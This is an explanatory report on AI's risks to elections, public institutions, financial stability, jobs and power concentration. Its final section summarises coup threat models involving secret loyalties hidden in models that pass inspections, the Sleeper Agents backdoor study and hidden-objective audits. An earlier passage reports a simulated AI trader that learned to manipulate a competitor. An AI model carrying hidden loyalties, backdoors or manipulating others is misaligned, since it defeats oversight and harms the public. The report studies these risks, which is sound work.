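One reply is that conversation differs from advertising. Voters can ignore an ad, but someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer, and the chatbot can respond to each doubt. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, far below the 21 points for an open conversation about basic income. This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot be persuaded, but it does not address the point about attention. The skeptics are probably right about elections so far. Their argument will weaken if many more people ask AI how to vote, because voters would then be seeking out the advice that influences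 them.

### Romania's annulled election

People often cite Romania as the first country to annul an election because of AI. The far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with 23 percent of the vote, after most polls had put him in single digits. He had declared no campaign spending. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

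Little of the public evidence involved AI. Intelligence documents that the president declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, payments to people who promoted Georgescu, and cyberattacks on election systems. They contained little sign that AI had written the messages or talked with voters. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees, does use AI, but it has done so for years. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate. At an effect of 21 percentage points, a campaign would need nearly 1.7 million full conversations to win that many votes, and nobody has reported anything like that in Romania.

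The case is better evidence of the harm that hidden money and coordinated accounts can do. It also shows that a remedy can do serious harm. Nobody could determine how many votes the campaign had changed, so the court had to choose between accepting a result that many people distrusted and canceling the votes of more than nine million citizens. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not cancel an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

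### AI in the 2026 US midterms

AI was much more visible in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voters used chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, and may have done so in meaningful numbers for the first time in an American election, according to a New York Times report that Free Systems quotes. But on the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, only about 0.7 percent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms, although the users were registered voters. The share may have been higher in October, after the experiment ended.

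Campaigns can also use AI in their ads, and the danger depends on how they use it. Replacing stock footage with AI images misleads nobody about a candidate, but a deepfake, a realistic fake recording of a real person, can make a candidate appear to say things they never said. A count of AI ads would therefore be more useful if it separated these two uses.

### Seven threats to institutions that hear the public

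Democracy also depends on what happens between elections. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues from the University of Toronto and other institutions, describes government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments and complaints; institutions turn them into decisions; and the public learns of the decisions and responds. The draft sets out seven ways AI could break this loop.

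| Threat | How it would weaken democracy |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People who rely on a few similar models describe problems in the same few ways |
| Belief reinforcement | An assistant that remembers its users and agrees with them makes their views harder to change |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments, appeals and requests exceed what officials can read |
| Epistemic flood | People produce plausible content faster than others can check and correct it |
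| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model also adopt values that its developer chose |
| Power concentration | Institutions that need fewer people have less reason to answer to them |

Homogenization and reinforcement can happen at once. Two people may hold increasingly firm and opposite views on immigration while describing the issue in the same terms, because both learned those terms from similar models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace both effects partly to training. Developers reward answers that seem safe and helpful, which narrows the range of ideas a model expresses, and users tend to like being agreed with. Companies have some reason to correct this narrowing, because scientists want original ideas from AI. They have less reason to do so in government and legal work, where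 people often prefer cautious language.

Mass requests can overwhelm officials even without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. AI makes such a campaign much cheaper, and filters only partly solve the problem. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments from citizens and 90,000 that a single group generated. A filter that catches 95 percent of the generated comments and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the genuine ones will block comments from 500 citizens. The remaining 14,000 comments will still include 4,500 generated ones, or nearly a third. A stricter filter would remove more generated comments but also reject more genuine ones.

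A flood of AI-generated content strains everyone who checks facts. In January 2024, a robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 people in New Hampshire to "save their vote" for November instead of voting in the primary. The call was cheap to make, but investigators in several states had to trace it and officials had to correct it. Content that turns out to be true adds to the strain, because journalists still need time to check it.

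Unauditable authority concerns decisions about citizens, such as refusing someone a benefit. Human officials can also hide their reasons, but a court can question them under oath. An AI system may give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, it may make millions of decisions, and trade secrets may keep outsiders from examining it. Better methods for explaining models would help with inaccurate explanations, but not with the number of decisions or the secrecy.

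Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare normative centralization to dependence on foreign payment networks or satellite navigation. A government that loses access to such a service knows someone is pressuring it, but it may not notice that a model treats some policies as more reasonable than others. Countries can reduce this dependence by adapting open models, but they still need computer chips and someone to decide which values the adapted model should have.

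States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they do not depend on them for taxes. The argument about power concentration is that citizens could lose bargaining power in a similar way, and in several areas at once, if AI replaced workers, officials and soldiers.

The draft is useful because it identifies dangers that a test of a single model would miss, such as a flood of comments that can each be polite, accurate and legal. Its evidence is uneven, though. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider all seven threats already visible to some degree, but they mostly combine earlier studies and do not measure how much any institution has weakened. For example, they cite a study of 900 people in which personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but tailoring added less than half a point in the much larger experiment on 707 issues.

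### Better arguments and better consultations

AI can also improve political discussion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations as better, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Nobody changed their position on the policy under discussion.

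Governments can also redesign consultations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe online platforms where people vote on short statements instead of sending long comments. Software groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements with support across groups. Submitting the same argument many times gains little on such a platform, but fake accounts could still distort the result, so the organizers must verify that participants are real people. A panel of randomly selected citizens avoids most of this problem because nobody can sign up fake participants.

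### Labels, platform duties and tests for manipulation

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission responded to the New Hampshire robocall by ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law on phone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. It later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

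No general federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. More than half of the states have laws on political deepfakes, and these typically require a label or ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election. An unlabeled AI ad may be legal, especially if it uses AI only for background images. Courts also limit what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms and the other on free speech grounds.

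The EU has more rules. Its regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, requires each ad to carry a label showing who paid for it and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Article 50 of the AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but legislators postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2027. The requirements may not apply to an assistant that favors a candidate by accident, because nobody intended it to influence votes.

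Labeling AI-generated messages may not protect people from being persuaded by them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found such messages to be less persuasive when labeled. Labels are most useful on deepfakes, which deceive only if people believe the recording is real, and less useful on chatbots, whose users already know they are talking to a machine.

The largest online platforms have a broader duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. In December 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had met this duty in Romania. This approach works better than labels against coordinated accounts, because a platform can detect patterns across thousands of accounts that no single viewer would notice.

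Model developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation, but not necessarily other damage to democracy. A developer could begin with an experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, testing the model in its normal form, with instructions to persuade, and with extra training. The developer must also define a capability level that the model has not yet reached, and "more persuasive than human experts" would no longer work for text conversations. It could instead define levels by how long the persuasive effect lasts, or by how much the model can persuade people who have not agreed to a political discussion.

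The developer would also have to measure reach, as Velez and colleagues recommend. A model that moves opinion by 10 points in a test is a small danger to an election if one user in 10,000 discusses politics with it, but a large one if half of its users do. To look for covert persuasion, the developer could ask each new version the same political questions and compare the answers. Outside auditors could do this too, because a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes.

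Companies already take some precautions. Before the midterms, Anthropic used more than 600 variations of election questions to check whether Claude would search the web for current information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding registration deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT from a service that works with election officials. Such measures reduce the number of voters who get a wrong date, but a model can give the right date and still favor a candidate. Auditors can test for favoritism from outside, but only the company knows how many voters asked the model about the election. To judge the risk to a particular election, a regulator would need both the audit results and the company's usage figures for the weeks before the vote.

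## Financial markets and jobs: two tests of economic stability

Financial systemic risk is the danger that trouble at a few banks, funds or markets spreads until the financial system can no longer make payments or lend. AI could add to this danger if many firms use similar models to trade, depend on the same suppliers or lend too much for data centers. AI could also destabilize an economy by replacing workers faster than they can find new jobs. In autumn 2026, AI shares fell sharply and some AI companies had to pay more to borrow, but the Bank of England saw little effect on the wider financial system. The evidence on jobs points mainly to losses among young workers in certain occupations.

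### Why bank supervisors had tools before AI law did

In the 2008 crisis, banks that needed cash sold bonds, which pushed down the bonds' price. Other banks that owned the same bonds then recorded losses, and some had to sell too. Supervisors who checked each bank separately could miss this chain of losses, just as a check of one AI product can miss the combined effect of many.

Governments responded by giving some authorities the job of protecting the whole financial system. The G20 countries founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate this work internationally. Britain created the Financial Policy Committee, whose main task is to find and reduce systemic risks, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

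The committee can make banks hold a capital buffer, which is extra money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The Bank of England also runs stress tests, in which banks calculate what they would lose in an imaginary crisis. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* describes one scenario in which unemployment doubled and the economy shrank by 5 percent. Both tools can work without a complaint from a victim and without anyone knowing in advance what will cause a crisis. AI law has nothing comparable. The EU's Code of Practice, for instance, mentions economic security only as an example for developers to use when they look for risks.

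Supervisors still had to work out how AI fits into this system. In 2024 the FSB identified shared suppliers and similar market behavior as weak points. It reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI, and in June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for financial firms that adopt it. A British parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and described its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

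### Ten funds and one model

Competing funds all have good reason to buy the most accurate AI model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) recounts how Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can leave everyone worse off, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

Suppose ten funds face a day of confusing news. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly selling $1 billion of shares, and the market can absorb $4 billion of sales before prices fall sharply. The table compares ten funds that make mistakes independently with ten that all follow the same model.

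| | Independent funds | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given fund sells by mistake | 10% | 10% |
| Average mistaken sales | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance that five or more funds sell | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten sell | One in ten billion | 10% |

A sharp fall is about 60 times as likely with the shared model, but a supervisor inspecting any single fund would find the same error rate in both cases.

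Real firms lie between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to. If *N* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70, so they were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 forecasters, and a thousand copies with the same correlation would also be equivalent to about 1.4.

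The researchers traced much of this similarity to a common stage of training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between different models was about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The test used fairly small models and quiz questions about common misconceptions, so the exact numbers may not apply to trading.

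### How AI traders behave in simulations

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, directly tested the trading decisions of seven models in 64 scenarios. After setting aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, they found that the rest was more alike in more capable models. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Begin and colleagues found that mixing models helps, but buying from several companies may help less as their models improve.

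Similar behavior among AI traders can sometimes help a market. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market in which a share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely, because the AI traders all corrected the same errors.

The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the true value rose to $120, many of the AI traders valued the share at less than $100 and sold it. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate and no other source contradicted them. But an attacker could try something similar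 with fake news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another simulation, in which an AI trader learned to manipulate a competitor through posts on a social feed and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat a classic experiment on herding, in which each participant receives a private clue about an investment and sees what others chose. The agents followed their own clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). The agents did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximize profit.

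This result addresses only part of the problem, because agents that ignore the crowd can still all sell at once if they read the same news and analyze it in the same way. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in real markets. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026) cites research in which hedge funds that disclosed using AI had less similar returns than other funds, but notes that none of these studies observed the funds' signals or orders directly.

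In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told other central bankers that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for research and other low-risk tasks. She thinks this could change quickly. In *Project Logos*, the Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to simulate a market of AI portfolio managers. The project was still in progress in June 2026, when BIS last updated its description.

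Breeden also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a crash. Stock exchanges already pause trading after steep falls. Switching off only the AI traders would be riskier, because some of them might have ended the crash by buying. A less drastic step would be to have large funds tell supervisors which models they use, since supervisors can't test for shared errors without knowing which funds use the same model.

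### A few suppliers for many banks

Banks also rent AI models and computing power from companies outside the financial system. If several banks use the same supplier, one outage can stop all of them from making payments. Their customers then miss their own payments, and businesses short of cash need loans when banks are least able to provide them.

The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* reports that three cloud providers account for 73 percent of AI infrastructure across financial firms. The figure is a rough measure of dependence because it seems to come from a 2024 survey that counted how often British firms named each provider, not how much computing they bought. Dependence on a shared supplier has caused failures before. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. As AI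 finds more software flaws, banks will have to install patches faster, with less time to check them for similar mistakes.

A faulty AI model could be harder to notice than an outage. If an update made a model slightly worse at judging business loans, a dozen banks that used it might lend to the wrong companies for a year before the losses appeared.

Financial law already covers some technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can inspect the 19 critical technology providers they named in November 2025, which include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, and in July 2026 the Financial Policy Committee stressed the need to put it into operation.

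The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks planned to do in wartime, or whether important firms should have fully separate backup systems. Separate systems would most directly reduce dependence on a shared supplier, but they are expensive, and two backups that run on the same cloud would fail together.

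The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also pointed out that an AI agent can give different answers to the same request, while a payment system has to produce one definite result. Someone must therefore decide who covers the loss when an agent sends money by mistake.

### Borrowing to build data centers

AI can also threaten the financial system without any bank using it. The American "hyperscalers" Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for much of the world's spending on data centers, which they used to fund mostly from their own income. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

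The borrowing grew even faster than expected. AI companies issued about $450 billion of debt in 2026 by October, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion. Many of these commitments do not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data center that a hyperscaler promises to rent for years. The lenders then depend on the hyperscaler's rent payments, even though it has borrowed nothing from them.

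Some of the income behind these loans is circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, and its share price may rise too. If the AI company cannot raise money the following year, the chip maker loses both a customer and some of the value of its investment. Another problem is that some loans run for ten years or more, while the data centers securing them can become outdated much sooner.

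Bank of England staff examined a crash of this kind in July. They assumed that US shares would fall 45 percent over six quarters and that the gap between companies' borrowing costs and government bond yields would widen by 3.5 percentage points. British output would be 2.2 percentage points lower, with about half of that loss coming from more expensive credit and about a third from lower share prices. British banks had already withstood worse in earlier stress tests. However, government bond markets kept working well in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

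In October 2025, the IMF warned about high share prices and the market's dependence on a few technology companies. A year later, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said of AI companies that "everybody's priced to be a winner" (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On November 5, two days after US elections in which many winning candidates had promised to limit data centers, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent. Investors lost more than $3 trillion that day, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese report on Goldman Sachs research. Later that month, companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in a week, then partly recovered. The index fell again on December 4, to 24,187, slightly below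 its November 5 close, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

The effect on lending was uneven. Lenders measure risk by the spread, which is how much more interest a company pays than a government. Spreads for American companies were already close to their March highs on November 4, the day before the crash, so the crash did not cause that rise. Goldman Sachs blamed it mainly on the huge supply of new AI bonds. In early November, AI companies had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more on new bonds than existing bonds paid, compared with less than 0.07 for other companies. On a $25 billion bond, the difference is at least $27 million a year, which a hyperscaler can easily afford.

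Weaker companies had more trouble. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) cites a Reuters report that banks and loan investors had tightened terms for AI infrastructure. In late November, insuring $10 million of debt from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, against default cost about $1.3 million a year, compared with about $356,000 for Oracle's debt, according to the site's *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red*. The site uses AI to help write its articles, so these figures are less reliable than the others.

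| | The Bank's July scenario | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | Down 45% over six quarters | Nasdaq Composite about 12% below its October record on November 5 |
| Corporate spreads | Up 3.5 percentage points | Near March highs of 0.93 points for safer companies and 3.35 for riskier ones |
| Effect on Britain | Output down 2.2 points | Limited spread between markets, and a resilient financial system |

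The last entry is a judgment from the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The sell-off reached credit for AI companies, but by late November there was no sign that it had damaged British banks. The sell-off was a fairly mild test compared with the scenario. Some hedge funds made the swings larger by selling shares to reduce their borrowing, and in a deeper fall they might have to sell government bonds too. The Bank also called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it hard for a lender to know how much it could lose.

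AI is one possible subject for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, in which banks, insurers and funds report how they would react to a crisis and to one another's actions. The current exercise, on private lending, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest early evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records for millions of American workers to track employment by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist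 with them.

Critics point to other possible causes of the decline. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring. The decline also began around the time ChatGPT appeared, before most employers had changed how they worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same companies, so company-wide troubles cannot explain the result. The comparison does not rule out a cause that affected programmers everywhere, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations.

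Other studies found little change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but saw tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

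These findings are compatible. If the affected young workers make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment lowers total employment by only 0.26 percent, even if none of them finds other work. A company can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so the effect would appear first among job seekers, not in layoffs. These studies describe the labor market before the most capable models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about how those models will affect employment.

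### Call centers and the Philippines

Call centers are a good place to look for further effects because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

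In the Philippines, however, contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Companies may be moving their remaining call center work to cheaper countries while AI reduces the total amount. The association's figure also includes other office services, and the association has an interest in presenting its industry as healthy. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that AI has already made call center workers unnecessary.

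The worldwide decline is about 2 percent a year. Call centers normally lose many employees each year, so most could shrink at this pace by not replacing those who leave. The pay cuts hurt the people affected, but a decline this slow is unlikely to destabilize an economy.

### How displacement could become a crisis

Job losses are more dangerous when they happen quickly. Suppose a country has ten million workers and AI replaces one million of them. If this takes ten years and each displaced worker needs six months to find another job, about 50,000 are out of work at any time, or 0.5 percent of the workforce. If it takes one year, hundreds of thousands of people compete for the same vacancies, and most will need much longer than six months.

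The job losses would also hurt the government's budget. In this example, each worker earned $50,000 a year and paid 30 percent of it in tax, and the unemployed receive $20,000 a year. Employers save $50 billion in wages and pay $10 billion to a foreign AI supplier, so their profits rise by $40 billion. The government taxes profits at 20 percent, and the owners spend a quarter of the rest. The table shows the yearly effect while all one million workers are unemployed, both if the profits stay in the country and if they leave.

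| Yearly change, in billions | Profits stay | Profits go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | −$15 | −$15 |
| Unemployment benefits | −$20 | −$20 |
| Tax on profits | +$8 | $0 |
| **Government budget** | **−$27** | **−$35** |
| Spending by displaced workers | −$15 | −$15 |
| Spending by owners | +$8 | $0 |
| **Total spending** | **−$7** | **−$15** |

When people spend less, shops and restaurants lose customers and may dismiss workers whom AI could not replace. The government may be unable to help because its income has fallen too. People without wages may also miss mortgage payments, which would hurt banks. The example leaves out lower prices and new kinds of work, which over time have offset the harm from earlier waves of automation. These benefits may arrive too late if the change is fast.

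AI shares are likely to crash if AI proves less useful than investors expect, while mass job losses are more likely if it proves very useful. A country could still suffer both, for example if AI replaces many workers but competition keeps the companies selling it from making money. Stress tests that include high unemployment cover some of this danger, but they usually assume that jobs return when the economy recovers. The Bank of England left AI's effects on the labor market out of its July analysis and plans to study them separately.

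### Tax, income support and AI law

Governments have several ways to respond, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-related layoffs | Show where AI is replacing workers | Employers may not know the cause or want to admit it |
| Wage insurance | Pay part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job | Does not help people who find no job |
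| Basic income | Support everyone without asking why they lost work | Very high cost |
| Tax on AI use | Replace some lost wage taxes | Also discourages AI that helps workers |
| Higher taxes on capital | Collect more as income moves from wages to profits | Owners can move profits abroad |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Give citizens part of the gains | Share prices may fall when people need the money |

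Wage insurance suits the call center workers who found new jobs at lower pay. If someone's pay drops from $30,000 to $24,000, a program that covers half the difference would add $3,000 a year. The United States once ran a small program of this kind for older workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade.

A basic income would also reach people who find no work. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, or around three fifths of current federal revenue. In a three-year American trial, low-income people who received this amount worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024). This modest effect would matter less if AI had already reduced the demand for labor. The cost is the more serious obstacle, at least until AI makes the economy much larger.

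Some tax reforms would make sense even if AI replaces few workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took more than 25 percent of labor income but only about 5 percent of the return on equipment and software. Suppose a worker costs an employer $100,000, of which $25,000 is tax, and software for the same job costs $90,000, of which $4,500 is tax. The employer will choose the software, although the worker would be cheaper without taxes. More equal tax rates would remove this advantage without requiring a legal definition of AI or robots. A special tax on AI use would need such a definition, and companies could avoid the tax by running their models in another country.

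These measures belong mostly in tax and labor policy. A dismissed worker needs income whether the cause was AI, foreign competition or a bad manager, and a law that helped only workers displaced by AI would lead to disputes over why each person lost their job. AI regulators also have little power over job losses. A developer can make a model refuse to help with a weapon, but it cannot sensibly make the model refuse all work that people used to do for pay. The EU's AI Act regulates systems that choose or manage employees, but it does not require employers to keep jobs that AI can do.

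AI law can still help by requiring developers to disclose information. Developers know which industries use their models and for which tasks, often long before job losses appear in official statistics. Regulators could require the largest developers to publish this information every few months, without identifying customers. The same reports could show bank supervisors how many financial firms rely on the same model, a number that no single bank can calculate. Bank supervisors and labor ministries would then decide what to do, since they already have the money, staff and legal powers.

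## Who controls advanced AI: coups, corporate structure and market power

Power concentration means that a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. AI could contribute because a few companies sell the most capable models, and because whoever controls such models could use them in place of employees, officials or soldiers who might refuse an order. There is good evidence that AI markets are concentrated, but the use of AI to seize a state is still hypothetical.

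Pope Leo XIV described the concern in non-technical terms in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). A year earlier, he had said he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical criticized the power of a few rich employers over workers. He thought AI raised similar questions about dignity, justice and labor. This kind of moral argument does not depend on predicting what AI will be able to do, but it also does not establish how much power is too much.

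### Markets, influence and the state

Market power, political influence and control of the state leave different evidence and fall under different laws.

| Kind of power | What the group can do | Evidence | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Raise prices or shut out rivals without losing many customers | Market shares, prices, contracts | Competition law |
| Political influence | Change what officials decide | Donations, lobbying records, public contracts | Rules on lobbying, campaign money and procurement |
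| Seizure of the state | Govern without anyone being able to remove it lawfully | Past coups, tests of AI models | Constitutions, criminal law, military command |

Market power and the military influence needed for a coup can exist separately, but one kind of power can lead to another. For example, a ministry that relies on a single company's model to collect taxes will hesitate to fine that company.

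AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. These sums don't show how much the spending has influenced politicians.

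### How AI could make a coup easier

The most extreme case is a coup carried out with AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that very advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. The paper covers people who use AI to take power, not AI that takes power for itself.

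In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report, Davidson first discussed coups that do not involve AI. These need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but legislators met anyway and voted the order down within hours. The constitutional court later said this was partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders halfheartedly.

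Suppose each person who learns of a plot has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 82 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers often refuse together once a few have refused. Still, a leader who gives orders to obedient machines needs to persuade fewer people, which leaves fewer who might expose the plot.

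Davidson and colleagues describe ways AI could enable a coup. A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, perhaps in the name of efficiency. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but later works for that person. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every inspection and then take part in a coup. If the model helped develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

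A small group could also have exclusive access to the strongest models, giving it the equivalent of a very large staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else had weaker tools or none. The models would not need hidden loyalties. Restricted releases, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, create a temporary advantage of this kind even when the purpose is defensive.

Secret loyalties are the easiest of these dangers to study in existing models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings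 or training data, did not. Auditors therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden goal, but a much smaller chance if the company lets them use only the finished product. These goals were also much simpler than a plan to support a coup.

### Safeguards against a coup and objections

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, and to apply those rules to their own executives. They also want companies to check for secret loyalties in their models and share their strongest models with several outside parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

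Buying AI systems from several providers can lower or raise the risk of a coup, depending on how much damage one disloyal system can do. Suppose each provider's system has a 5 percent chance of containing a secret loyalty. If an army buys everything from one provider, the chance that disloyal systems could carry out a coup is 5 percent. If it divides the work among three providers and a coup would need at least two of their systems, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. But if any one system could carry out the coup alone, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Using three providers also achieves little if all three build on the same underlying model, as with the ten funds that shared a trading model.

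One objection is that armies and ministries adopt technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI in general. A government would have to buy large numbers of machines before it could do without soldiers, and legislators and journalists would probably notice. Workers could also strike, and other countries could refuse to recognize the new rulers. These are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close, but they are less reassuring over the long run, because a strike has little effect once machines can do the strikers' work.

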